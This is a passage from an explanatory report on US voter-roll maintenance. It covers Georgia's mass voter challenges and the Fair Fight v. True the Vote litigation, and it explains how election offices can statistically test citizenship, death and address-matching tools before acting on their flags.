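Georgia's first case was *Majority Forward v. Ben Hill County Board of Elections*, which a Democratic-aligned nonprofit brought against Ben Hill and Muscogee counties in December 2020. Reagan, Williams and colleagues (2023), researchers for the federal courts, list it with the True the Vote litigation. In an emergency ruling before the runoffs, Judge Leslie Gardner barred the two counties from removing challenged voters on the basis of NCOA data. The ruling formally bound only those counties, but Forsyth's board relied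 on a federal ruling of this kind when it dismissed Schneider's 28,500 postal matches.

Whether Forsyth's other removals were lawful depends on what counts as an individual inquiry. Pachuta argues that a board may act on individualized information at any time, and says Forsyth's members spent hours reviewing data on particular voters. Andrew Garber of the Brennan Center responds that a mass challenge is still systematic if the board votes on each voter separately. The North Carolina decision favours Garber where the evidence is a database match repeated for each name, since separate votes add no information. Pachuta's argument is stronger under that decision where the challenger supplied different documents for each voter and the board read them, though removing a voter for moving would still require the notice.

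The Arizona case now before the Supreme Court will probably not resolve this, because it concerns people who were never eligible to vote, while most challengers allege that a properly registered voter has moved.

### Fair Fight v. True the Vote

Fair Fight, a voting-rights group founded by the Democrat Stacey Abrams, sued True the Vote over the 2020 challenges under a different law, Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act. It prohibits anyone, including private groups, from intimidating, threatening or coercing people for voting, or attempting to do so. After a trial of about seven days, Judge Steve Jones ruled for True the Vote on January 2, 2024.

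Jones found that the list's data "utterly lacked reliability" and that the group's approach "verges on recklessness," as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Appeals Court Could Crack Down on Anti-Voting Group’s Dangerous Mass Voter Challenges*. He still held that the plaintiffs had not proved intimidation. He believed Berson's testimony that the challenge had frustrated and discouraged him, but no defendant had contacted Berson, and Berson could not connect the man who filed the challenge to any of them.

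True the Vote argued that section 11(b) requires a direct connection between the voter and the person accused of intimidation, and that the First Amendment protects its challenges. Under President Biden, the Justice Department filed a brief urging the Eleventh Circuit to reverse Jones's ruling. At oral argument in May 2025, the three judges seemed to doubt that Jones had properly considered whether True the Vote had *attempted* to intimidate voters, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Appeals court skeptical True the Vote’s voter challenges were not intimidation* (2025). The group's lawyer called it "an open-and-shut appeal." The panel set no date for a ruling, and Democracy Docket's *Georgia Voter Intimidation Challenge* lists the case as ongoing.

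A careless list of challenges is not necessarily an attempt to intimidate voters, because a group can submit thousands of bad matches that it believes are correct. Section 11(b) was not written to punish poor record linkage. The publicity may be better evidence for Fair Fight, which cited True the Vote's announcements of hundreds of thousands of challenges and its reward for reports of fraud.

### The challengers' case

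Jason Frazier, the Fulton County challenger whose searches helped shape EagleAI, describes himself as "free labor trying to help the system" and says he wants absentee ballots to go to the right addresses. Alton Russell, the Republican chairman in Muscogee County, told a reporter that he had nothing against anyone's right to vote: "I'm saying they need to vote wherever they live." Russell's statement appears in an article on the ACLU of Georgia's page *Thousands of Georgia voters’ eligibility challenged before election*.

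The challengers' best argument is speed. A dormant registration can stay on Georgia's roll for more than eight years before routine maintenance removes it, while an upheld section 229 challenge removes it immediately, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. ProPublica found that challenges sometimes identified errors, many of which counties would have corrected anyway, though in some cases later. Richards says boards never seriously considered the challenges he helped prepare. "They just denied it," he told the State Election Board. His complaint is fair for the 28,500 names that the Forsyth County board dismissed together, though the board had a legal reason.

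But much of the delay is the NVRA's waiting period, and a quicker procedure removes the protection that period provides. Private challenges also add little to what the state does itself. In 2023 Georgia wrote to about 875,000 voters who had moved or not voted for several years, more than a hundred times the number whom private citizens successfully challenged the next year, according to Colorado Newsline's *Brennan Center report predicts mass voter challenges likely in midterm elections* (2026). Officials in several counties told ProPublica that they knew of no challenge that had led to a successful prosecution for fraud.

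Many challenges also concerned records with only minor errors. At one Fulton hearing in March 2023, the board took up about 4,000 of Frazier's challenges to supposedly invalid addresses, most of which had the wrong compass point after the street name, such as "SE" for "NE." Chris Ramsey, a teacher whose cancer treatment had weakened his immune system, drove into Atlanta, paid $20 to park and waited nearly two hours to address a clerical error that he had already tried to correct. Frazier said that nobody had to come in person and blamed the county for not explaining this. A voter he had challenged challenged him in return for being registered at a business address. Frazier, who sells vegetables from his farm at his house, called that challenge "frivolous."

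Critics suspect a partisan motive. Among the roughly 800 people Frazier challenged who had voted in a Fulton primary, 78 percent had most recently voted in the Democratic one, compared with 67 percent of the county's primary voters. For Schneider's challenges, the figures were 28 and 22 percent. These gaps are modest and could arise without any intention to target Democrats, since renters, students and people who move often are more likely to have records that look wrong. Several other Fulton challengers' lists were more than 90 percent Democratic, which is harder to explain that way.

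### Other states

Most states allow some form of private challenge, but Georgia is unusual in expressly allowing an unlimited number. The Brennan Center asked for records from nine states, including Michigan, Pennsylvania and Texas, and counted 185,232 challenges in 2024. Officials accepted at least 5,477, or about 3 percent. The true total is probably higher, because some offices kept no records or refused to release them.

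Few private challenges concerned citizenship, despite the attention to noncitizens. Protect Democracy's *Analyzing mass voter challenges in 2024* examined about 35,000 challenged records from Georgia and five other states and found 34 that concerned citizenship. Challengers look for people who seem to have moved, because postal and property records are public and citizenship records are not.

In 2026 activists took up the federal lists of suspected noncitizens, and Garber predicted in July that mass challenges would be an "integral strategy" in the midterms. By May 1, nine states had enacted 12 laws that the Brennan Center classifies as restricting voting, some of which expand private citizens' power to challenge other voters.

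## How to test a tool before its flags are used

Nobody established how many of the voters challenged in Georgia were ineligible, and election offices have acted on flags from most of the tools described so far without testing the tools first. *The Future of Voter Registration* (2023), a research review, found little rigorous evaluation of any kind of list maintenance. Yet the usual test, checking a random sample of the flags against other evidence, is not difficult.

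### Existing standards and how far they bind

No body certifies software that checks voter rolls, and no federal law sets a minimum accuracy for it. The Help America Vote Act requires states to match new registrations against licence or Social Security records, but it doesn't define "match" or "verify," according to Project Vote's *No Match, No Vote* (2010), so each state chooses its own method. *Husted* also left states free to choose what evidence of a move starts the removal process. The Bipartisan Policy Center notes that the law therefore makes no distinction between a piece of undeliverable mail and a match through ERIC. The NVRA also doesn't specify what evidence would show that a registrant is not a citizen.

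*Improving State Voter Registration Databases* (National Research Council, 2010) gives the most detailed technical advice. Its committee believed that many states, perhaps most, had designed their matching rules by intuition and never validated them. It recommended that a person review every removal a computer proposes, and that states publicly compare any new matching procedure with the one it replaces. It also wanted a body such as the Election Assistance Commission to set acceptable error rates and publish a standard test file, so that vendors could show how their software performed on the same records. The recommendations are not binding, and in 2025 the Bipartisan Policy Center was still asking Congress to authorize a standard.

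Other federal guidance is voluntary or too general to settle whether a tool is accurate enough. The Election Assistance Commission's 2005 guidance, which the council quotes, advises states to make their checks of new registrations "accurate and efficient." The Justice Department enforces the NVRA and issues guidance on it, but guidance cannot add a standard that the statute lacks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) advises organizations to test a system before they deploy it and to keep measuring it afterwards. That is sound advice, but the framework is voluntary and was not written for elections, and most voter-roll tools apply fixed rules instead of machine learning.

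Agreements with USCIS come closest to a binding rule. ProPublica reviewed the agreements of 12 states, which require officials to take further steps when SAVE does not confirm citizenship, ending with asking the voter for proof. Federal auditors found that from 2012 to 2016 most agencies that SAVE prompted to verify a case further did not finish doing so, according to Biometric Update, a trade news site. Election offices also face an obstacle that benefit offices usually do not. If an office has only a voter's Social Security number and the Social Security Administration finds no record, USCIS does not let the office request a manual check. The office can only correct its own data or tell the voter to contact Social Security. Even if an office follows every term, it checks only individual cases and does not learn how often the tool is wrong.

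The Bipartisan Policy Center's 2025 framework, which a task force of 41 state and local election officials endorsed, proposes that two records should count as a match only if they agree on name, date of birth and at least one more identifier, such as the last four Social Security digits or an address. Crosscheck's matches on name and birth date alone would have failed this standard. Texas's 2019 list largely met it, but about 25,000 of the names still did not belong there, so flags need testing even when the matching rule is good.

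### Defining the flag and freezing the data

An office should first write down, in one sentence, what a flag means. The sentence should be a statement that someone can check, such as "this person died before June 1" or "this person was not a citizen on June 1." "The two records differ" is not enough, because it can be true of an eligible voter.

The definition of a flag matters a great deal with SAVE. In one set of results that ProPublica reported, SAVE identified 0.04 percent of voters as noncitizens, about twice the rate in the Bipartisan Policy Center's later study. It could not find another 3.1 percent or needed more information about them. On a roll of ten million, that would be 4,000 voters identified as noncitizens and 310,000 whom SAVE could not confirm. An office that writes to both groups needs to test both, because results for the 4,000 can't be applied to the 310,000.

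The office should then freeze the matching rule and record the date of every file used in the match. If someone loosens the rule or loads newer data during the test, the sample no longer represents the list. Missouri's lists of suspected noncitizens shrank within weeks, at least partly because SAVE had gained passport data.

Recording the dates is hard because the same field can mean different things in different states' files, and even within one state's. Arizona accepts a licence issued after October 1, 1996, as proof of citizenship, and its election database used the issue date to check this. When a driver renewed an older licence or replaced a lost one, the file often showed the newer date. The Bipartisan Policy Center reports that the state therefore wrongly recorded roughly 200,000 people as having proved their citizenship. Nobody noticed until shortly before the 2024 election. Testing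 the database with one invented driver, who had a 1990 licence and a 2005 replacement, would have exposed the fault.

### Drawing and checking the sample

A computer should draw the sample from the complete list of flags, giving each the same chance of selection. People who answered a letter or cases that looked odd to a clerk are not a random sample. If the tool flags voters for different reasons, as ELLY does, the office should sample each reason separately, because high accuracy on obituaries would not make up for low accuracy on commercial addresses.

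The evidence used to check a flag must come from a source other than the record that produced it. For a suspected noncitizen, it could be a passport, a naturalization certificate or the original registration form. Colorado and Arizona let election officials learn which documents a driver showed the licence agency, and a birth certificate or passport in that file usually settles the citizenship question without a letter to the voter. Jury records make poor evidence because some citizens claim to be noncitizens to avoid serving. For a suspected move, the best evidence is the voter's own answer.

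Letters about a move often go to the address the election office thinks the voter has left, which partly explains why so few people reply. In 2010, officials in Orange County, California, sent the names of 1,000 inactive voters to Experian, a credit agency, which found a newer address for more than half. The county wrote to both addresses, and voters were far more likely to answer the letter sent to the new one. Writing to both addresses when testing a tool would make the test faster and leave fewer cases unresolved.

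Reviewers should not know which cases the tool flagged, because it is easy to read an ambiguous record as confirming a flag. Including some registrations that the tool did not flag helps keep reviewers from assuming that every case was flagged. They should classify each case as eligible, ineligible or unresolved, and the office should report all three totals.

### What 300 checked flags can show

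Suppose a tool flags 1,800 voters, and the office samples 300 of them and finds that 66 are eligible. The estimated share of wrong flags is

66 ÷ 300 = 22 percent.

Another sample of 300 would give a slightly different figure. The usual formula for the margin of error at 95 percent confidence, where *p* is the share found and *n* the size of the sample, is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.047.

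So probably about 17 to 27 percent of the flags are wrong, which puts precision between 73 and 83 percent. On the full list, between 310 and 480 eligible voters are flagged.

An office that checks 300 randomly chosen flags and finds no eligible voters among them still cannot rule out an error rate of about 1 percent. If 1 percent of the flags were wrong, the chance that all 300 would be right is 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5 percent. On a list of 100,000 flagged names, a 1 percent error rate would mean 1,000 eligible voters flagged.

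| Flags checked | Likely range if 22% are wrong | Highest likely rate if none are wrong | Eligible voters that rate implies on a list of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% to 30% | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 17% to 27% | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 19% to 25% | 0.3% | 300 |

The margin of error depends almost entirely on the number of flags checked, so a long list takes hardly more work to test than a short one. At 20 minutes per case, one clerk can check 300 cases in about two and a half weeks.

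Unresolved cases widen the range more than chance does. If 44 of the 300 remain open, the share of wrong flags in the sample is between 22 percent, if all 44 are ineligible, and 37 percent, if all are eligible. Adding the margin of error at each end gives a range of about 17 to 42 percent for the whole list. An office that drops the open cases, or counts them as ineligible without saying so, will make the tool look more accurate than the evidence shows.

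The office also has to say which group its error rate covers. The Washington Times reports that E-Verify, which employers use to check new hires, wrongly flags fewer than two in 1,000 applicants. That rate is a share of everyone checked, so, as with SAVE, a large share of the flags could still be wrong.

### Finding what the tool misses

Checking a sample of flags cannot reveal the ineligible voters the tool missed. Sampling unflagged voters rarely helps, because so few of them are ineligible. If the tool had missed one noncitizen for every 10,000 voters on the roll, a random sample of 300 unflagged voters would include no noncitizens 97 times out of 100.

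A good way to test a tool is to add known cases to the file and count how many it finds. For deaths, an office can take 100 registered voters whose death certificates it holds, restore their old records in a test copy of the roll and run the check. If the tool finds 90, it misses about 10 percent, give or take six points. For moves, the office can do the same with voters who confirmed a move in writing.

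Citizenship is harder to test. The Institute for Responsive Government suggested that states send SAVE the records of voters who have shown a passport or birth certificate, along with invented records that match nobody. The voters' records test whether SAVE confirms citizens, and they should include some from people who naturalized recently. The invented records are less useful because they can show whether SAVE confirms people who don't exist, but not how often it confirms real noncitizens whom Social Security records wrongly list as citizens.

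The institute used invented records to avoid putting real noncitizens at risk. That worry is reasonable, because when SAVE flags people, USCIS refers them for possible investigation. USCIS could run the test itself, using records of permanent residents already in its files, and publish only the totals.

### Comparing groups of voters

An overall error rate can hide a much higher one for some voters, as it did in Wisconsin. State election chiefs warned DHS in December 2025 that SAVE might wrongly flag older people, naturalized citizens and women who had changed their names on marriage, according to Campaign Legal Center's *What Is the SAVE System?*. These errors are plausible because the Social Security Administration only began to collect evidence of citizenship systematically in 1978, its records often predate a person's naturalization, and a new surname can prevent a match.

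A test should compare results by race, sex, age and naturalized status. Few offices hold all these details. Most voter files give a birth date, but many do not record race. The documents a clerk collects while checking the sample will often show whether a voter naturalized.

Small groups need larger samples. If only 60 of the 300 sampled voters are Hispanic, the margin of error for them is about plus or minus ten points, so the sample would reveal only a very large gap. In Wisconsin, 2.7 percent of white voters and 6.5 percent of minority voters on the list used the flagged address. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference like that, an office would have to check about 470 flags in each group. It can draw extra cases from the smaller group and then weight the results to match the full list's proportions.

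The office should compare both the share of flags that are wrong and the share of eligible voters who are wrongly flagged across groups, because either rate can look fair on its own. Suppose that 20 percent of flags are wrong for naturalized voters and 20 percent for everyone else. If naturalized voters are a tenth of the roll but receive half of the flags, an eligible naturalized voter is nine times as likely as another eligible voter to be wrongly flagged. The office needs the first rate to judge how far to trust the list for each group and the second to see which voters bear the errors.

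### Keeping records after the test

The office should log every decision on a flag, including the version of the matching rule, the dates of the files, the fields that agreed, the evidence the clerk found, the clerk's name and the outcome. If a rule proves faulty, the office can use the log to find every voter it affected and undo the mistakes. The public can inspect list-maintenance records under the NVRA, but driver-privacy law limits what ERIC's members may disclose. The Bipartisan Policy Center suggests that Congress let those members publish individual records with the sensitive fields blacked out.

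After removals begin, the office should count how many of the people it removed register again at the same address or cast a provisional ballot that officials later accept. This count is a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. If wrongly removed voters turn out at the 41 percent rate in the Wisconsin study, 20 such cases suggest about 50 wrongful removals, and more if some people went home without asking for a ballot.

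Researchers can make the same comparison across many places. Swift and Loving used changes to more than 35.5 million registration records to measure how accurately election offices identify people who have moved. Nineteen states have adopted some version of Ohio's process since *Husted*, and the researchers found that making it mandatory reduced accuracy. They also found some evidence that belonging to ERIC lessens that reduction. States publish the voter files used in this research, but by the time the files show a problem, the office has already removed people. An office should decide before it starts removing people how many reinstatements would make it stop.

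### Matching proof to consequence

An office can reasonably act on weak evidence when a mistake costs little. The table shows one way to set the levels.

| Action | Cost if the flag is wrong | Evidence that should suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Internal review | A clerk's time | A flag, even from an untested rule, if the list is short enough to check |
| Letter asking the voter to confirm details | Worry, and a reply to write | Agreement on name, birth date and one more identifier, with nothing in the office's own files to contradict it |
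| Hearing, or a demand for documents by a deadline | Lost working time, and possibly the registration | A dated record about this voter from a source other than the one behind the flag |
| Removal | Possibly a vote | The voter's written confirmation or an official document that settles the point; for a suspected move, at least the notice and waiting period in section 8 |

The National Research Council made a similar distinction for deaths. It thought an office could cancel a registration without further investigation if the full name, full Social Security number, birth date and zip code all matched the federal death file. If the office had only the last four Social Security digits, even a perfect match was just a reason to investigate further. Referring a voter to a prosecutor needs at least as much proof as removing the voter from the roll, but Texas and Alabama made referrals based on raw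 flags.

A letter with a short deadline belongs in the third row of the table, because voters who don't respond are removed. Nadra Wilson, a Virginia voter born in Brooklyn, was given 14 days to affirm her citizenship, but the notice was forwarded from an old address and reached her after the deadline. The Bipartisan Policy Center proposes keeping such voters on the roll in a "challenged" status and having them affirm their citizenship when they next vote. Anyone who couldn't produce a required document at that point would get a provisional ballot. This is much safer than removal, but some voters whom True the Vote challenged in Georgia had trouble at the polls even though they never lost their registrations.

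### Weighing a missed registration against a wrongful removal

Whether 78 percent precision is good enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *r* be the number of ineligible registrations an office would be willing to leave on the roll to avoid one wrongful removal, and *p* the precision of the list. If the office removes everyone on a list of *N* flags, it makes *pN* correct removals and (1 − *p*)*N* wrongful ones. The removals do more good than harm only if

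*pN* > *r*(1 − *p*)*N*, which means *p* > *r* ÷ (1 + *r*).

If removing an eligible voter is as bad as missing an ineligible registration, any precision above 50 percent is enough. If a wrongful removal is ten times as bad, the list needs about 91 percent precision, and if it is 100 times as bad, about 99 percent. A list with 78 percent precision is good enough only if a wrongful removal is less than about three and a half times as bad as a missed ineligible registration.

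Existing figures give a rough idea of *r* if blocking a lawful vote is exactly as bad as counting an unlawful one. An ineligible registration affects the count only if somebody votes with it. About 6 percent of the noncitizens New Jersey removed had ever voted, as had about 21 percent of those Louisiana removed. If 41 percent of wrongly removed citizens would have voted, a wrongful removal is between two and seven times as harmful as a missed registration, and the list needs a precision of between 67 and 87 percent. Some removed voters will register again in time to vote, which lowers the required precision. Counting only votes in the next election would raise it, since the two states' figures cover past elections as well. People who think that taking a citizen's vote is worse than failing to stop an invalid one will want a higher precision. That is a decision for legislators, but a vendor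 makes it for them when it sets a matching threshold without explaining why.

In 2013, Kansas made a similar choice without a matching tool when it began requiring voter registration applicants to show documents proving their citizenship. A federal court later found 39 confirmed cases of noncitizens registering between 1999 and 2013. By 2015 the law had blocked about 31,000 applicants, 12 percent of the total, and more than 99 percent of those blocked were citizens. Federal courts struck it down. Scott Schwab, who supported the idea as a legislator and later became secretary of state, has since urged other states not to copy it.

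The argument against strict tests is that voter rolls already contain many errors and that caution leaves them uncorrected. In its recommendations for election officials, the Public Interest Legal Foundation calls the "chronic inaccuracy" of voter rolls the most significant problem in American elections. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative policy group, wants election offices to use commercial data to find outdated records before mail is returned as undeliverable, and argues that more accurate rolls lead to fewer rejected ballots and lower costs. In 2022, for example, Michigan had 8.2 million registered voters but only 7.6 million residents old enough to vote, and about 11 percent of registrations were in the NVRA's waiting period before removal.

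The errors cited in the argument are real, but testing does not cause them. Michigan's surplus comes mostly from the waiting period, which would apply however good the data were. Testing also does not prevent the use of commercial data. Orange County kept using it after its 2010 trial, and between 2012 and 2020 it updated the records of 74,100 voters whom it could not find in other ways. It asked voters about the new addresses before updating their records, which placed little burden on eligible voters.

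Testing can also speed up list maintenance. The Bipartisan Policy Center wants Congress to rank the kinds of evidence that a voter has moved and let officials act faster on the strongest, while keeping the full protections for weak signals such as not voting. Congress could justify a shorter wait only if someone had measured how often the strong evidence was wrong. Testing is hardest for small offices with few staff, which is a reason for states to test a tool once for all their counties.

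### Adding citizenship to the Social Security check

Election offices already use the Help America Vote Verification service (HAVV), run by the Social Security Administration, to check applicants who do not supply a driver's licence number. The office sends a name, birth date and the last four Social Security digits. The reply shows whether anyone with those details exists and whether the agency believes that person is dead. It does not include citizenship. Election officials have asked for that information, but the agency has refused, citing privacy law. The Bipartisan Policy Center wants Congress to add a citizenship check to HAVV.

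The Social Security Administration could evidently supply citizenship information, since it already sends DHS a "Citizenship/Foreign Indicator" in reply to each SAVE query, according to the League of Women Voters (2025). HAVV could return only that indicator, directly to the election office. The Help America Vote Act limits the use of HAVV data to running elections, whereas DHS may share SAVE records with its other branches for law enforcement, so new citizens would have less reason to fear that registering to vote could start an investigation. An act of Congress would also remove the main legal objection to the new SAVE, that the Social Security Administration has no authority to disclose these records.

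Social Security's citizenship records can be out of date because the agency has long relied on new citizens to report the change in person, as PolitiFact explains. SAVE can sometimes get past an outdated entry by searching immigration files, which HAVV cannot do. Medicaid offices have been allowed to check citizenship against Social Security data since 2009, and within a year they reported match rates of 93 to 99 percent. At those rates, a state that checked 100,000 applicants would fail to confirm 1,000 to 7,000 of them, most of whom would probably be citizens.

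Whether the proposal is a good one depends on what happens to the people HAVV fails to confirm. The Fair Elections Center (2025) argued that the agency's data sharing with DHS lets states impose a "backdoor" requirement for citizenship documents that Congress has declined to enact. The same could happen with HAVV if offices demanded papers from everyone it failed to confirm, as Kansas did from every applicant. The danger is much smaller if a record showing citizenship settles the question and any other reply only leads officials to search licence documents and then SAVE, while the registration goes ahead on the applicant's sworn statement. Supporters of stricter checks could fairly object that a noncitizen might then be on the roll for a few weeks.

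The check would also reach only part of the electorate, because HAVV covers applicants without a licence number and needs their Social Security digits. Only 66 percent of Wyoming's voters have those digits on their records, while Colorado, which copies them from its licence files, has full or partial numbers for 99.4 percent. Adding a field to HAVV would not require any state to remove voters. The SAVE Act, a bill in Congress that shares the federal service's name, would require states to set up programs to remove noncitizens and would let them check voters through SAVE and a different Social Security service, according to the James Madison Institute (2025), a free-market research group in Florida.

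Before the service went live, the Social Security Administration could run a test that states cannot run on a list held by DHS. Licence agencies could supply records of applicants who had shown a passport or birth certificate, with extra cases from people who had naturalized in the past year or got their Social Security numbers before 1978. The agency could then publish the share of each group that its records confirmed as citizens.
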